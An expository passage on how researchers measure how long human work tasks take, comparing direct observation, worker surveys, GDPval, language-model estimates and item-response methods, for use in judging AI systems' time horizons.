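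Asking people at random moments how long their current task takes in total requires no count of tasks, but it oversamples long tasks because they fill more of the day. The accountant from the previous section answers 780 ten-minute questions and writes 24 ten-hour reports a year, so the average task lasts 28 minutes. A random moment would fall during a report 65% of the time, and the tasks sampled this way would average 6.5 hours.

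### What studies of doctors measured

Health care has some of the most detailed observations of professional work. In *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice*, Sinsky, Colligan and colleagues (2016) had trained observers follow 57 American doctors in four specialties for a total of 430 hours. The doctors spent 27% of the office day face to face with patients and 49% on electronic health records and desk work. The observers could not follow them home, so 21 of the doctors also kept diaries, in which they reported one to two more hours of work each night.

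Software logs can cover far more people than direct observation. *Physician Time Spent Using the Electronic Health Record During Outpatient Encounters* (Overhage and McCallie, 2020) used logs from one record system, covering about 155,000 doctors and 100 million patient visits. Doctors used the system for an average of 16 minutes and 14 seconds per visit. Reviewing charts took 33% of that time (about 5.4 minutes), writing documentation 24% (about 3.9 minutes) and ordering tests or treatments 17% (about 2.8 minutes).

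These figures are close to durations per occurrence, because each patient visit can naturally be counted as one occurrence. But they are averages, and a note on a sore throat may take far less time than one on a patient with several chronic illnesses. The two studies' figures for computer time would match if a doctor saw 14 or 15 patients in an eight-hour day. That is plausible, but the check is loose because the observers' figure includes desk work away from the record system and the logs can include work done in the evening.

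Researchers also have to infer from logs when someone is working. Software that stops its clock after a minute without a click may leave out time a doctor spends thinking about a difficult result, while a ten-minute cutoff may count a conversation in the corridor as chart review. The software also records only the part of the task done on screen. The times that software teams log on development tickets have similar gaps.

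### Which work gets timed

Observation is labor-intensive. Sinsky and colleagues spent about 108 hours observing each specialty. The same effort for each of O*NET's 1,016 occupations would take about 109,000 hours, or 55 years of full-time work for one observer. A government could afford that, but observers would spend only about 14 eight-hour days on each occupation, too few to see most yearly tasks even once.

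Employers and researchers tend to time work that people repeat often in one place, because small time savings add up. Hospital wards and factories meet those conditions better than law firms. An observer in a law firm would also need access to confidential conversations, and might watch someone read for three hours without knowing which task the reading was for.

The workplaces that agree to take part may also be unusual. The practices in the study by Sinsky and colleagues were high-performing and had volunteered. Their doctors may have spent less time on paperwork than most, or more if they documented their work more thoroughly, and the study doesn't show which.

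People may also change how they work when someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. A nurse might skip a break and work faster, or follow every step of a procedure that she would normally shorten. Longer visits give people time to get used to the observer, and logs that run in the background mostly avoid the problem. Even with these remedies, there are too few observations of long, infrequent tasks, whose durations matter most for judging whether they are beyond an AI system's time horizon.

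## Asking workers how long a task takes

Surveys can cover the long, infrequent tasks that observers miss, provided that the question describes a definite piece of work. A worker can estimate how long an annual report takes without an observer having to wait for the next one. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) describes a large survey of this kind run at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers mainly wanted to find out how AI performance changes with task length, so they needed a human duration for every task. By July 2026 they had durations for 12,078 task instances, drawn from 6,648 O*NET task statements.

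### How the survey produced its durations

The team used GPT-4 to screen the 18,786 task statements in O*NET 29.2. For each statement, GPT-4 estimated how much time a text-only language model could save a worker of average expertise. The team kept the 11,768 tasks (63%) with estimated savings above 10%. The survey therefore has no durations for the other 7,018 tasks, which are mainly physical work such as surgery and equipment repair.

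A newer model, GPT-5, then wrote six instances of each remaining task, because a task statement alone has no definite duration. Each instance was meant to describe, in at most 150 words, a single realistic situation that would suit an experienced worker and need an answer of no more than three pages. GPT-5 also checked that each instance required only text, contained all the necessary information and represented a significant part of the O*NET task. It rewrote instances that failed, up to ten times. The team dropped 232 tasks that still lacked enough valid instances, leaving 69,216 instances of 11,536 tasks.

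The following examples show the range of the instances and of the times that workers gave for them.

| O*NET task | Instance | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes | Write three checks by hand for a party of five after the restaurant's till system fails, with discounts, two tax rates and a gift card | 5 minutes |
| Assist students who need extra help with their coursework outside of class | Plan a video call with a student whose literary analysis is due the next day | 30 minutes |
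| Create project status presentations for delivery to customers or project personnel | Prepare 10–12 slides on a software project that is running three weeks late | 4 hours |
| Devise programs to develop executive potential among employees in lower-level positions | Design a nine-month leadership program for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees | 1 week |

The team recruited workers through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants had to live in the United States, have an approval rating of at least 75% on the site and have worked in the relevant occupation for at least six months. Each participant chose a task from a list for their occupation and read one instance of it. If they did not understand the instance, or found it unrealistic or unrepresentative of the task, they received another. They then rated five answers written by different AI models, without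 knowing that AI had written them. They also reported how long the instance would take, how difficult it was and how often such work came up in their job.

According to the March 2026 version of the paper, the experience rule excluded 21% of the people who tried to take part, and 9.8% of participants failed more than one of four attention checks. The team also removed people who gave nearly identical ratings to everything, rushed through the pages, contradicted themselves or gave implausible times. Together, these quality checks removed about 35% of the data collected.

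### The distribution of durations

The median duration is 2.75 hours and the mean is 10.6. The middle 80% of instances take between half an hour and 25 hours, a 50-fold range.

The mean is almost four times the median because a few very long tasks add a great deal to the total. For example, five tasks that take 0.5, 1, 2.75, 8 and 40 hours have a median of 2.75 hours and a mean of 10.45, which is longer than four of the five tasks. In the survey, the shorter half of the instances accounts for at most 13% of the hours, since none takes longer than 2.75 hours.

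Durations like these often roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. In that case:

mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of duration. The survey's 10th and 90th percentiles imply that σ is about 1.53, which would give a mean of 8.8 hours. The actual mean is higher because the longest tasks are even longer than this curve predicts.

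The median describes a typical instance, so it is a better guide than the mean to whether an AI system's time horizon covers most of these tasks. The mean is the right figure for calculating total hours, but it depends heavily on the longest estimates, which are the hardest to check. The March version of the paper had 17,205 ratings of AI answers, and the July version had 60,845. Between the two versions, the median rose from 2.5 to 2.75 hours, the mean fell from 11.8 to 10.6 hours, and the 90th percentile fell from 30 to 25 hours.

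The survey gives a task that workers do once a year the same weight as one they do every hour, so neither average describes the typical piece of work in a working day. If frequent tasks are shorter, as the Office for National Statistics assumed in its weights, the typical piece of work lasts much less than 2.75 hours.

Durations also differ greatly between O*NET's 22 job families, which are broad groups of occupations. The table shows 14 of them. The number of time reports is the number of ratings divided by five, because each participant rated five answers.

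| Job family | Time reports | Average duration (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 545 | 21.3 |
| Computer and mathematical | 1,151 | 20.2 |
| Management | 1,302 | 16.8 |
| Life, physical and social science | 750 | 16.3 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 791 | 14.1 |
| Business and financial operations | 1,185 | 13.7 |
| Construction and extraction | 133 | 12.1 |
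| Legal | 120 | 10.1 |
| Educational instruction and library | 1,210 | 7.5 |
| Sales and related | 593 | 4.8 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 1,047 | 3.8 |
| Office and administrative support | 1,136 | 3.2 |
| Transportation and material moving | 222 | 1.4 |
| Healthcare support | 212 | 1.3 |

The order is plausible, since engineers and programmers work on longer projects than clerks and care assistants do. The first four families account for 31% of the time reports but 53% of the hours. Averages for the smaller families are imprecise. In March, durations across the whole sample had a standard deviation of 29 hours. If legal tasks vary as much, 120 reports give a standard error of about 2.7 hours, so the true legal average could easily be 6 or 14 hours.

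### What the times refer to

Each duration covers only the written part of a task, which can be a small part of the whole. A home health aide spends much of the day bathing, dressing and feeding clients, but a text-only instance cannot include this work. The 1.3 hours for healthcare support is therefore a poor measure of how long care itself takes. Similarly, the 12.1 hours for construction covers paperwork and planning rather than building.

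Supplying all the information in 150 words also removes some of the work. A project manager preparing a real status presentation may spend hours getting figures from colleagues, whereas the instance lists them. Workers may still have included that time in their estimates if they were thinking of their own projects. The three-page limit on answers also rules out many of the largest pieces of work, such as a full engineering design or a book chapter.

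Other features of the instances probably make them longer than ordinary work. GPT-5 was instructed to write scenarios that test "advanced knowledge and practical expertise", and the examples are full of complications, such as a restaurant check that involves a broken till, a three-way split and a gift card. Most checks are simpler. Participants confirmed that their instance was realistic and representative, which should have removed the strangest ones, but a waiter could consider this scenario realistic even if most evenings are much easier.

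Some instances are also ambiguous about which work to time. The leadership instance asks the worker to describe a program design and how to evaluate it. Writing three pages about that might take an afternoon, while designing the program could take weeks. The tutoring instance mentions a 30-minute video call, and the worker answered 30 minutes, which could be the length of the call rather than the time needed to plan it. The paper does not give the exact wording of the time question, so readers cannot tell which interpretation it encouraged.

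Long answers are also ambiguous, because "one week" could mean 40 hours of work or the 168 hours in a calendar week. The paper's charts mark 8 hours and one day as separate points, which suggests that a day there means 24 hours. If some participants meant working days, the conversion would have tripled their times. This would hardly affect the median, but it could raise the mean considerably.

### How reliable one person's estimate is

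Participants estimated how long an unfamiliar instance of a task would take from their experience of similar ones. They did not do the tasks, and nobody timed the work. Almost every instance has only one estimate. The 60,845 ratings come from about 12,169 sessions, at five ratings per participant, and that is barely more than the number of instances.

Each instance has only one estimate, so the data can't be used to measure how much workers disagree about the same piece of work. Many O*NET tasks have two instances in the data, but these describe different situations and usually have different judges. If one worker reports an hour and another reports eight, the gap may come from differences in the work or between the workers. Averaging the two estimates on a logarithmic scale would reduce random error only a little. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 2, the average is typically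 wrong by a factor of about 1.6.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of how well AI systems operate computers, had two people independently estimate the time for each of its 108 tasks, so disagreement between them is visible. Each person gave a range, such as 10–30 minutes or 2–5 hours. The researchers took the midpoint of each range and then the geometric mean of the two midpoints. If the two people had chosen those example ranges for the same task, the midpoints would be 20 and 210 minutes and the final estimate would be 65 minutes. Users could see from the gap between the ranges that they shouldn't rely on that estimate. A second person's estimate for even a few hundred of the MIT instances would provide the same kind of information.

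The order of the questions could also affect the estimates. Nearly all participants reported the time after reading five finished answers of up to 700 words each. A short, tidy answer might make the task look quicker than it is, while a poor one might remind an experienced worker of complications and lead to a longer estimate. Reading the answers may also have clarified what the instance required, which would make the estimates more consistent.

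Mertens and colleagues checked whether the order affected their main result. A pilot group of about 75 participants, who supplied 375 of the 60,845 ratings, had reported times before seeing any answers. Leaving this group out barely changed the slope relating task length to AI success, from −0.269 to −0.270. A small change was almost inevitable because the pilot makes up only 0.6% of the data. The check also compares only slopes, so it would not detect an effect that halved every time estimate.

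A third version of the calculation, labelled as using only times reported beforehand, gives a slope of −0.262. But it covers all 60,845 ratings, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that only the pilot group answered first. If the team has both times for every participant, comparing them directly would be a much better test. If not, randomly assigning some participants to answer first would settle the question at little expense.

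The exclusions probably improved the data, since paid online surveys attract some people who click through without reading. For some occupations, the team could verify participants' work experience directly, and it found no meaningful difference between the responses of verified participants and those of others who passed the quality checks. Removing implausible times is harder to evaluate because the paper does not give the cutoff. A report of three months for a restaurant check is clearly a mistake, but a strict cutoff would also remove correct reports of unusually long work, which would lower the mean.

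### Times from professionals' own work

OpenAI instead had professionals create tasks from work they had done, to build *GDPval*, a set of tasks for comparing AI systems with professionals (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and 220 of the tasks are public. The occupations are those with the highest total wages among mostly digital occupations within nine large sectors of the American economy.

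These professionals had more experience than the MIT participants were required to have. Each needed at least four years in the occupation, and the average was 14. They also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each reported how long the task took in real life, and other professionals in the same occupation then reviewed the times and corrected errors. Every task had at least three human reviews of its overall quality, and five on average.

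| | MIT survey | GDPval, all tasks | GDPval, public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instances | 12,078 | 1,320 | 220 |
| Source of the tasks | Written by GPT-5 | Professionals' own work | Professionals' own work |
| Minimum experience | 6 months | 4 years | 4 years |
| Median duration | 2.75 hours | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| Mean duration | 10.6 hours | 8.6 hours | 9.5 hours |

The GDPval paper's summary statistics give an average of 9.5 hours for the public tasks, but its analysis of speed and cost uses 404 minutes, or 6.7 hours. Its introduction mentions an average of 7 hours. The paper does not explain the difference, so the median of 5 hours is a safer figure to quote. In the full set, one task of 605 hours raises the mean from 8.2 to 8.6 hours.

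GDPval's higher median partly reflects how OpenAI chose the tasks. An automated check flagged submissions that looked too simple, such as tasks that would take five minutes, and the professionals could revise them. Three quarters of the tasks in the full set take at least two hours. Most GDPval tasks also combine several O*NET tasks, while each MIT instance represents part of one. GDPval records one time for a report that involves gathering data, analysing it and presenting the results, but O*NET might list those steps separately. The GDPval times are therefore realistic for whole assignments but hard to assign to individual task statements. The public tasks cover only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks in their occupations.

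The means are closer once the mix of occupations matches. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) sorts GDPval's 44 occupations into job families, including eight occupations in sales, seven in management and six in business and finance. Weighting the MIT average for each job family by its number of GDPval occupations gives a mean of 10.0 hours, compared with 9.5 hours in GDPval's summary statistics for the public tasks. The match is encouraging because the two teams obtained their tasks so differently. However, it is much weaker against GDPval's other average of 6.7 hours, and both sets of durations are self-reported, so they could share the same bias.

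### Which way people misjudge time

Psychologists have compared people's estimates with measured times, usually for short tasks in a laboratory. People often underestimate how long a task will take, which is called the planning fallacy. One explanation is that they plan too optimistically and forget about interruptions. Another is that they remember past tasks as shorter than they were and base their predictions on those memories. Roy and Christenfeld (2007) tested this second explanation in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*.

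Roy and Christenfeld's two experiments supported the memory explanation. Estimates of past and future durations had a similar bias, and experience with the task and the delay before estimating affected both kinds of estimate in the same way. People tended to underestimate future durations, but not when the task was new to them. Roy and Christenfeld suggest that people start from a general idea of how long that kind of task takes, then adjust it for the particular case. If they start too low, the estimate can be too low even after a sensible adjustment.

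This matters for both surveys because they deliberately recruited people who knew the work. Experience helps workers understand what a task involves, but these experiments suggest it also biases them towards short estimates. The MIT participants were almost predicting, since they had not done the instance they were judging. GDPval's professionals were recalling real work, possibly long after they finished it.

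The direction of the error also depends on the length of the task. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting from 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate tasks shorter than about 2 minutes and underestimate longer ones, both when recalling a task and when predicting one. This pattern is called compression because the estimates span a narrower range than the true durations.

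Nearly all the tasks in the two surveys take longer than two minutes, so extrapolating from the experiments suggests that workers underestimate most of them, and the longest ones most of all. This extrapolation goes well beyond the experiments, whose longest task lasted 15 minutes, less than a tenth of the MIT median. The crossover point may also depend on what people are used to. Someone used to three-hour reports might overestimate the time for a twenty-minute report and underestimate it for a thirty-hour one. The survey's median could then be about right, while its short and long durations were both too close to the median.

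The spread of the reported times cannot show whether this happened, because random errors widen the distribution while compression narrows it. If a worker's estimate follows

log(reported time) = *a* + *b* × log(true time) + random error

with *b* below 1 for compression, and the random errors are unrelated to the true times, then the variance of the reported logarithms is:

*b*² × variance of the true logarithms + variance of the errors

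For example, if the true logarithms had a standard deviation of 1.5, *b* were 0.9 and the random errors had a standard deviation of a factor of 2, the reported logarithms would have a standard deviation of 1.52. The distribution would look correct, even though random error alone would make about a third of the estimates wrong by more than a factor of 2.

Unlike laboratory volunteers, paid professionals may also have reasons to give long estimates. A task that takes two days sounds more impressive than one that takes two hours, and GDPval's screening discouraged tasks that looked too short. Reviewers from the same occupation could correct obvious exaggerations, but they might share the habit of describing their work as time-consuming.

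Zeinali and colleagues provide some evidence that GDPval's times could be too long. They use recorded times from experts who did the 220 public tasks without AI, including time spent reading the request, studying the source files and checking the work. Their published results cover the time saved on tasks where an AI system's output matched or beat the expert's, about 58% of tasks after weighting by economic importance. These results imply that the experts averaged about 3.2 hours per task on those tasks. The remaining tasks would have to average about 11.5 hours for the overall average to reach even the lower GDPval figure of 6.7 hours.

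A gap that large is possible, because AI systems do better on GDPval's shorter tasks and some occupations have larger economic weights than others. The experts also received complete instructions and files, while the original professionals may have included time spent finding out what their client wanted. Even so, the recorded times are a reason not to lengthen every reported duration based on the laboratory findings.

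## Language-model estimates of time per O*NET task

Language models can estimate times for nearly every O*NET task at little cost. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues spent $250 on GPT-5.2 queries to cover 876 occupations and about 17,500 task statements, more than twice as many as the MIT survey. They paid workers another $1,290 to check the results in only five occupations. Other researchers have asked language models for weekly hours or for the share of time that broad kinds of work take up. The BRIDGE project infers human time from how often AI systems succeed at a task, without asking a model for an estimate.

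### Ranking tasks by length

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first tried the obvious approach of asking a model how long each task takes, but found that the answers could not all be right. When they multiplied the model's durations by O*NET's frequencies, the total exceeded the hours people work according to the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly labour force survey.

They therefore asked GPT-5.2 the easier question of which of two tasks in the same occupation takes longer to do once. The model compared every pair, so an occupation with 20 tasks required 190 comparisons. It could also answer that the two tasks take about equally long or that it could not decide. The team discarded those answers and any to which the model gave a probability below 70%. They combined the rest into a single ranking using Copeland's method, which orders tasks by how many comparisons they win and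 lose.

The model is prompted to ignore how often a task is done, leave out idle waiting and assume that the worker has no generative AI. In the prompt, cleaning a home once or answering one phone call counts as one instance of a task. For work that takes several sessions, such as writing a book, an instance is the time a typical worker spends making meaningful progress in one day.

That last rule makes the ranking much less useful for comparisons with AI time horizons, because a ten-hour credit assessment and a sixty-hour one could both count as a day's work. The rule can also conflict with O*NET's frequencies. An author who finishes one book a year may tick "yearly or less", while the model's ranking is based on the length of a day's writing. Combining the frequency of whole books with the rank of a single session is likely to give writing too little time.

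### Turning the ranking into hours

To get from an order to durations, the team needed frequencies and a total. They converted O*NET's top three frequency categories into 7, 2 and 1 occurrences a day, slightly fewer than Bouquet and Sheffi's 8, 3 and 1. For rarer tasks, they adjusted the counts to the hours and weeks that people in each occupation work. They then looked for durations that meet two conditions:

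Σ (occurrences per day × hours per occurrence) = 7 hours

duration of each task ≥ duration of the next task in the ranking + ε

The seven hours leave one hour of a standard working day for breaks and for work that O*NET does not list. The margin ε sets a minimum gap between the durations of neighbouring tasks. Many sets of durations can satisfy both conditions, so the team picked the one with the largest difference between the longest and shortest task. They found it with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under such constraints.

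An invented job with three tasks shows how much that choice can matter. The ranking puts reports first, then meetings, then phone calls, and the margin is 15 minutes. The table compares the solution with the largest difference to the one that spreads the day most evenly.

| Task | Times per day | Duration, largest difference | Hours per day | Duration, most even | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
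| Write a report | 0.1 | 67.5 hours | 6.75 | 23.3 hours | 2.33 |
| Hold a meeting | 1 | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 2.33 |
| Answer a call | 7 | 0 | 0 | 20 minutes | 2.33 |

Both solutions fit the ranking, the frequencies and the seven-hour day, but the first allows no time for phone calls. A larger margin would leave fewer solutions. With a margin of 5 hours 50 minutes, only one remains, in which a call takes no time, a meeting takes 5 hours 50 minutes and a report takes 11 hours 40 minutes. But then the margin, which nobody measured, would determine the durations.

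In the real calculation, the ranking with its margins did not fit into seven hours for 64% of occupations, so the team removed ranking constraints, starting with the shortest task, until it did. A task without a ranking constraint can have any duration down to zero. The paper does not state the value of ε.

The team tested how much the solution could vary by searching for others that met the final constraints. They measured the distance between two solutions as the square root of the sum of squared differences in hours per day. In the average occupation, the most distant alternative they found was 1.5 hours away, equivalent to moving about 64 minutes a day from one task to another. In the worst case it was 6.05 hours away, equivalent to moving more than four hours. They also repeated their analysis with the most even time shares, and their conclusions about AI exposure barely changed.

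These tests show that the method usually gives a fairly definite answer, but a large margin would produce a definite answer even if it were wrong. A large margin would also tend to space durations evenly. In an evenly spaced list of 20 tasks that starts at zero, the longest task is only twice as long as the median. In the MIT survey, the 90th percentile was nine times the median, although that figure combines many occupations. Where the margin determines the result, the method probably makes the longest tasks too short.

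### Checks against workers and ratings

The strongest evidence for the method concerns the ranking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited 86 full-time workers through Prolific and kept the 52 who passed practice questions, an attention check and a consistency test. The workers compared pairs of tasks from their own occupation and could edit the resulting ranking. The researchers then combined the rankings within each occupation and measured agreement using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

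| Occupation | Workers | Method and combined ranking | Average worker and combined ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources managers | 10 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 10 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Lawyers | 10 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Software developers | 11 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Customer service representatives | 11 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.50 means two rankings agree on 75% of pairs, and 0.66 means 83%. The method agrees with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical worker does. This is a good result, especially since the combined ranking includes each worker's own answers but not the model's.

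However, the check covers only order, so it would have given the same result if every report took ten times as long as estimated. All five occupations are also mostly desk work, so the check provides little evidence about nurses or farm labor contractors.

In these estimates, how often a task is done is a poor guide to how much working time it takes. O*NET's frequency ratings had a statistically significant rank correlation with the estimated time shares in only 131 of the 876 occupations, and the average correlation in those was −0.32. Importance ratings had a significant correlation in 504 occupations, with an average of 0.47 among them. Whether a task was core or supplemental explained just 1.3% of the variation in time.

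If these estimates are right, rare tasks usually take long enough to make up for their rarity, as the Office for National Statistics assumed. But the calculation itself favours that result, because GPT-5.2 probably ranks many frequent tasks as short, and the calculation can give tasks at the bottom of the ranking almost no time.

Weighting tasks by time instead of by core or supplemental status changes which jobs look most exposed to AI. Eleven of the 25 most exposed occupations drop out of the top 25, and nine of those are clerical or customer service jobs. For insurance claims clerks, the exposed share falls from 80% of weighted tasks to 68% of working time. For judicial law clerks, it rises from 39% to 91% because a few exposed research and drafting tasks take up most of the estimated day. For forest and conservation workers, who mostly cut trees and operate machinery, it falls from 29%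 to about 4%. The direction of these changes is plausible, but the percentages depend on task durations that nobody has measured.

### Asking for weekly hours

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) estimates time shares more directly. Anthropic gives its language model, Claude, an occupation's title and full O*NET task list, and Claude estimates how many hours a week a typical worker spends on each task. Anthropic then divides each estimate by the sum to get shares that add up to 100%, so it tells Claude in the prompt not to worry about the total.

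Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their working time writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs, or 9.2 and 6 hours of a 40-hour week. Its estimates for testing, documentation and meetings were smaller.

Seeing the whole list helps the model avoid counting the same hours under more than one task, and dividing by the total makes the shares add up to 100%. However, the division can also spread an error in one task's estimate to the shares of the others. Suppose Claude's estimates for a job total 50 hours, including 11.5 for coding, so coding's share is 23%. If Claude had instead overestimated meetings by 10 hours, the total would be 60 and coding's share would fall to 19%, although the coding estimate had not changed. The division also assigns all working time to the listed tasks, so any work that O*NET leaves out makes every listed task's share too large.

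The phrase "a typical worker" is also ambiguous for tasks that only some workers do. If 20% of an occupation's workers spend ten hours a week on a task and the rest spend none, the average is two hours, but the typical worker spends none. The prompt does not specify which figure to estimate, and it omits O*NET's relevance ratings, which would help the model estimate the average.

Anthropic weighted the productivity gains from individual tasks by their time shares, which are the right quantity for that purpose. As with the credit analysts, though, time shares cannot replace hours per occurrence. The next table shows how long each instance of writing and maintaining code would last at different frequencies if a programmer spent 9.2 hours a week on it.

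| How often the programmer does it | Duration of one instance |
|---|---|
| 24 times a year | 20 hours |
| Twice a week | 4.6 hours |
| Daily | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Three times a day | 37 minutes |
| Eight times a day | 14 minutes |

An AI system with a one-hour time horizon would have a better than even chance of success in the last two cases and a worse than even chance in the others. Claude's estimate of 23% is consistent with all five, so it can't be used to work out how long each piece of coding takes. An estimate of hours per occurrence can't be used on its own to work out the share of the week spent on coding. If each piece takes an hour, the programmer would spend about 23% of the week on coding by doing nine pieces, but only 5% by doing two.

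Researchers could estimate a task's duration by dividing Claude's estimate of the weekly hours spent on it by its O*NET frequency, but the two sources may define an instance of the task differently. Anthropic separately asks Claude how long the work in individual conversations would take a professional. Unlike a task statement, those transcripts show a particular piece of work.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their time shares with Anthropic's for 16,510 tasks. The rank correlation was 0.55, and one set explained 24% of the variation in the other. Their estimates of duration per occurrence had a rank correlation of 0.54 with Anthropic's estimates from conversations. The two methods use very different questions, so this agreement shows that they capture something in common. But it is not fully independent evidence, because the team chose the 70% probability cutoff partly for giving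 the highest correlation with Anthropic's estimates. Both methods also rely on language models, which may have learned the same misconceptions about jobs.

Anthropic calls its time allocations approximate. It tested the conversation estimates for consistency across prompts and against logged software work, but it did not report similar tests of the weekly hours.

### Time shares for broader kinds of work

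Using fewer, broader tasks also makes the question easier. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) uses time shares in an economic model of how automation changes wages. It uses language models to identify the skills behind each of O*NET's 18,796 tasks, then groups tasks that need similar skills into 38 clusters, such as "Providing Customer Service" and "Performing Physical Labor".

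OpenAI's o3-mini-high then estimated how workers in each of 93 occupation groups divide their time among the clusters. Freund and Mann call these model estimates time diaries. A single cluster accounts for more than half of working time in only two groups, and for more than a quarter in fewer than 30% of the groups. Most jobs therefore appear to combine several kinds of work.

Unlike Anthropic, Freund and Mann compared their method with workers' reports of how they spent their time. In a supplement to a 2012 German employment survey, workers divided a day's work among 17 activities, including teaching, repairing and cleaning. Freund and Mann had the language model estimate the share of time spent on each activity and compared the results in occupations with at least ten respondents. The correlation within an occupation averaged 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.31. These figures imply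 that the model's shares explained about 39% of the variation in the workers' answers, on average, and far less in some occupations.

The method did worst for clerical jobs. Many clerks reported spending time on "programming", but Freund and Mann think some of them took this to mean using a computer. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from errors in the survey responses. Across occupations, the two sources agreed most on teaching and caring, and least on promoting and cleaning. Some of the agreement may come from the model's training data, which Freund and Mann point out probably included published summaries of time-use surveys.

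Freund and Mann's other checks are weaker. The model's time shares for another set of work activities mostly correlated at 0.6 to 0.7 with O*NET's importance ratings. But the prompt had told the model to consider each task's importance and frequency before converting its assessment into time, and never told it to consider how long one occurrence takes. The agreement could therefore mean that the model was partly estimating importance. They also report a correlation of 0.89 between shares for large occupation groups and averages of the shares for the smaller groups within them, which shows that the model's estimates are consistent but not that they are accurate.

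The clusters are too broad to give durations for individual O*NET tasks. For example, "Processing and Analyzing Records" includes both preparing reports and analysing accounts. Even if a model correctly estimated that this cluster takes up 30% of a job's hours, the estimate would not show which tasks filled those hours or how long each one took.

### What a model has to guess

Some O*NET statements give a model a reasonable idea of how much work is involved. "Clean and polish vehicle windows" probably refers to one vehicle, although a bus has many more windows than a car. "Prepare reports of activities, evaluations, recommendations, or decisions" gives almost no indication of how long the work takes. Anthropic notes that a report-writing task can take five minutes or five days. The task instances in the survey by Mertens and colleagues took from less than a minute to more than a week.

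A time estimate also requires an assumption about the worker. METR's contractors showed that familiarity with a project can make a large difference to how long a task takes, even among capable people. Instructions to consider a "typical worker" narrow the range, but don't specify how familiar that worker is with the client or the files.

The third unknown is which tools the worker has. An accountant whose software imports bank records may finish in minutes what takes another an afternoon of typing. AI makes this problem worse because many workers already use it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explicitly exclude generative AI, whereas Anthropic's prompt for weekly hours does not mention it. Claude could reasonably give different answers for a programmer in 2021 and one in 2026.

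A rough calculation shows why the size of the job deserves the most attention. Suppose a model's guess about size is typically wrong by a factor of 4, its guess about skill by a factor of 2 and its guess about tools by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale:

exp(√((ln 4)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²)) ≈ 5.0

Specifying the size exactly would reduce the typical error to a factor of 2.2, while specifying only the worker and the tools would leave it at a factor of 4.

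Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, have a language model spell out the guesses behind its time estimates. The model plays a worker in an interview with a labour economist. It first invents a job title, an employer and years of experience, then breaks the task into steps and gives the minutes for each. In one example, the invented worker spends 30 minutes clarifying requirements with a product manager and 45 minutes reviewing existing code and documentation. Readers can judge whether those steps are realistic, which they couldn't do if the model gave only a total such as "3 hours". But the estimate applies to an invented situation, and a different employer could lead to a different time. The model also tended to add steps that belonged to other tasks, so the team used a language model to remove them.

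Comparing pairs of tasks avoids some of the guessing, because the order of the tasks stays the same even if a beginner takes twice as long on all of them. Differences in size and tools can still change the order, so the option to answer "cannot decide" is valuable.

Even if a model knew the full range of a task's durations, its estimate would depend on whether it reported the typical duration or the average. Suppose reviewing a contract takes one hour in nine cases out of ten and 40 hours in the tenth, while preparing an invoice always takes two hours. The invoice takes longer in a typical case, but the contract review takes longer on average, at 4.9 hours. GPT-5.2 was asked which task is "typically more time-consuming", but the seven-hour total requires average durations. A ranking that is correct for typical cases can therefore be wrong for total hours when some tasks occasionally take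 very long.

### Inferring human time from AI success

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, avoid guessing from descriptions by using AI systems' results on benchmark tasks. If harder tasks for AI also take people longer, a task's failure rate should reveal something about its human duration. The method uses item response theory, which test designers developed to measure students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time:

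probability of success = σ(*a* × (*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the AI system's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. As in METR's formula, σ is the logistic function, so a system has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The fit uses only successes and failures, giving a high *b* to tasks that strong systems fail and a high *θ* to systems that solve hard tasks.

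The resulting scale has no units. Liu and colleagues attach it to human time using METR's 170 tasks, for which durations were already available:

log(human time) = slope × *b* + constant

The line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time on those tasks. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder than a 15-minute one would take a person about 2.9 hours. The team can then estimate the human time for any other benchmark task from its fitted difficulty, without a description of the task or a person to attempt it.

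These predictions were tested on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition problems. For 92.3% of the tasks, the prediction was between half and twice the time taken by the first team to solve the problem, even though the method never sees the problem itself. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which did read the descriptions, ordered the tasks well but consistently overestimated their times. However, the first team's time is shorter than a typical competitor's. The test also left out problems that no AI system had solved, which are the most likely to lie beyond current time horizons, because their difficulty estimates would be unreliable.

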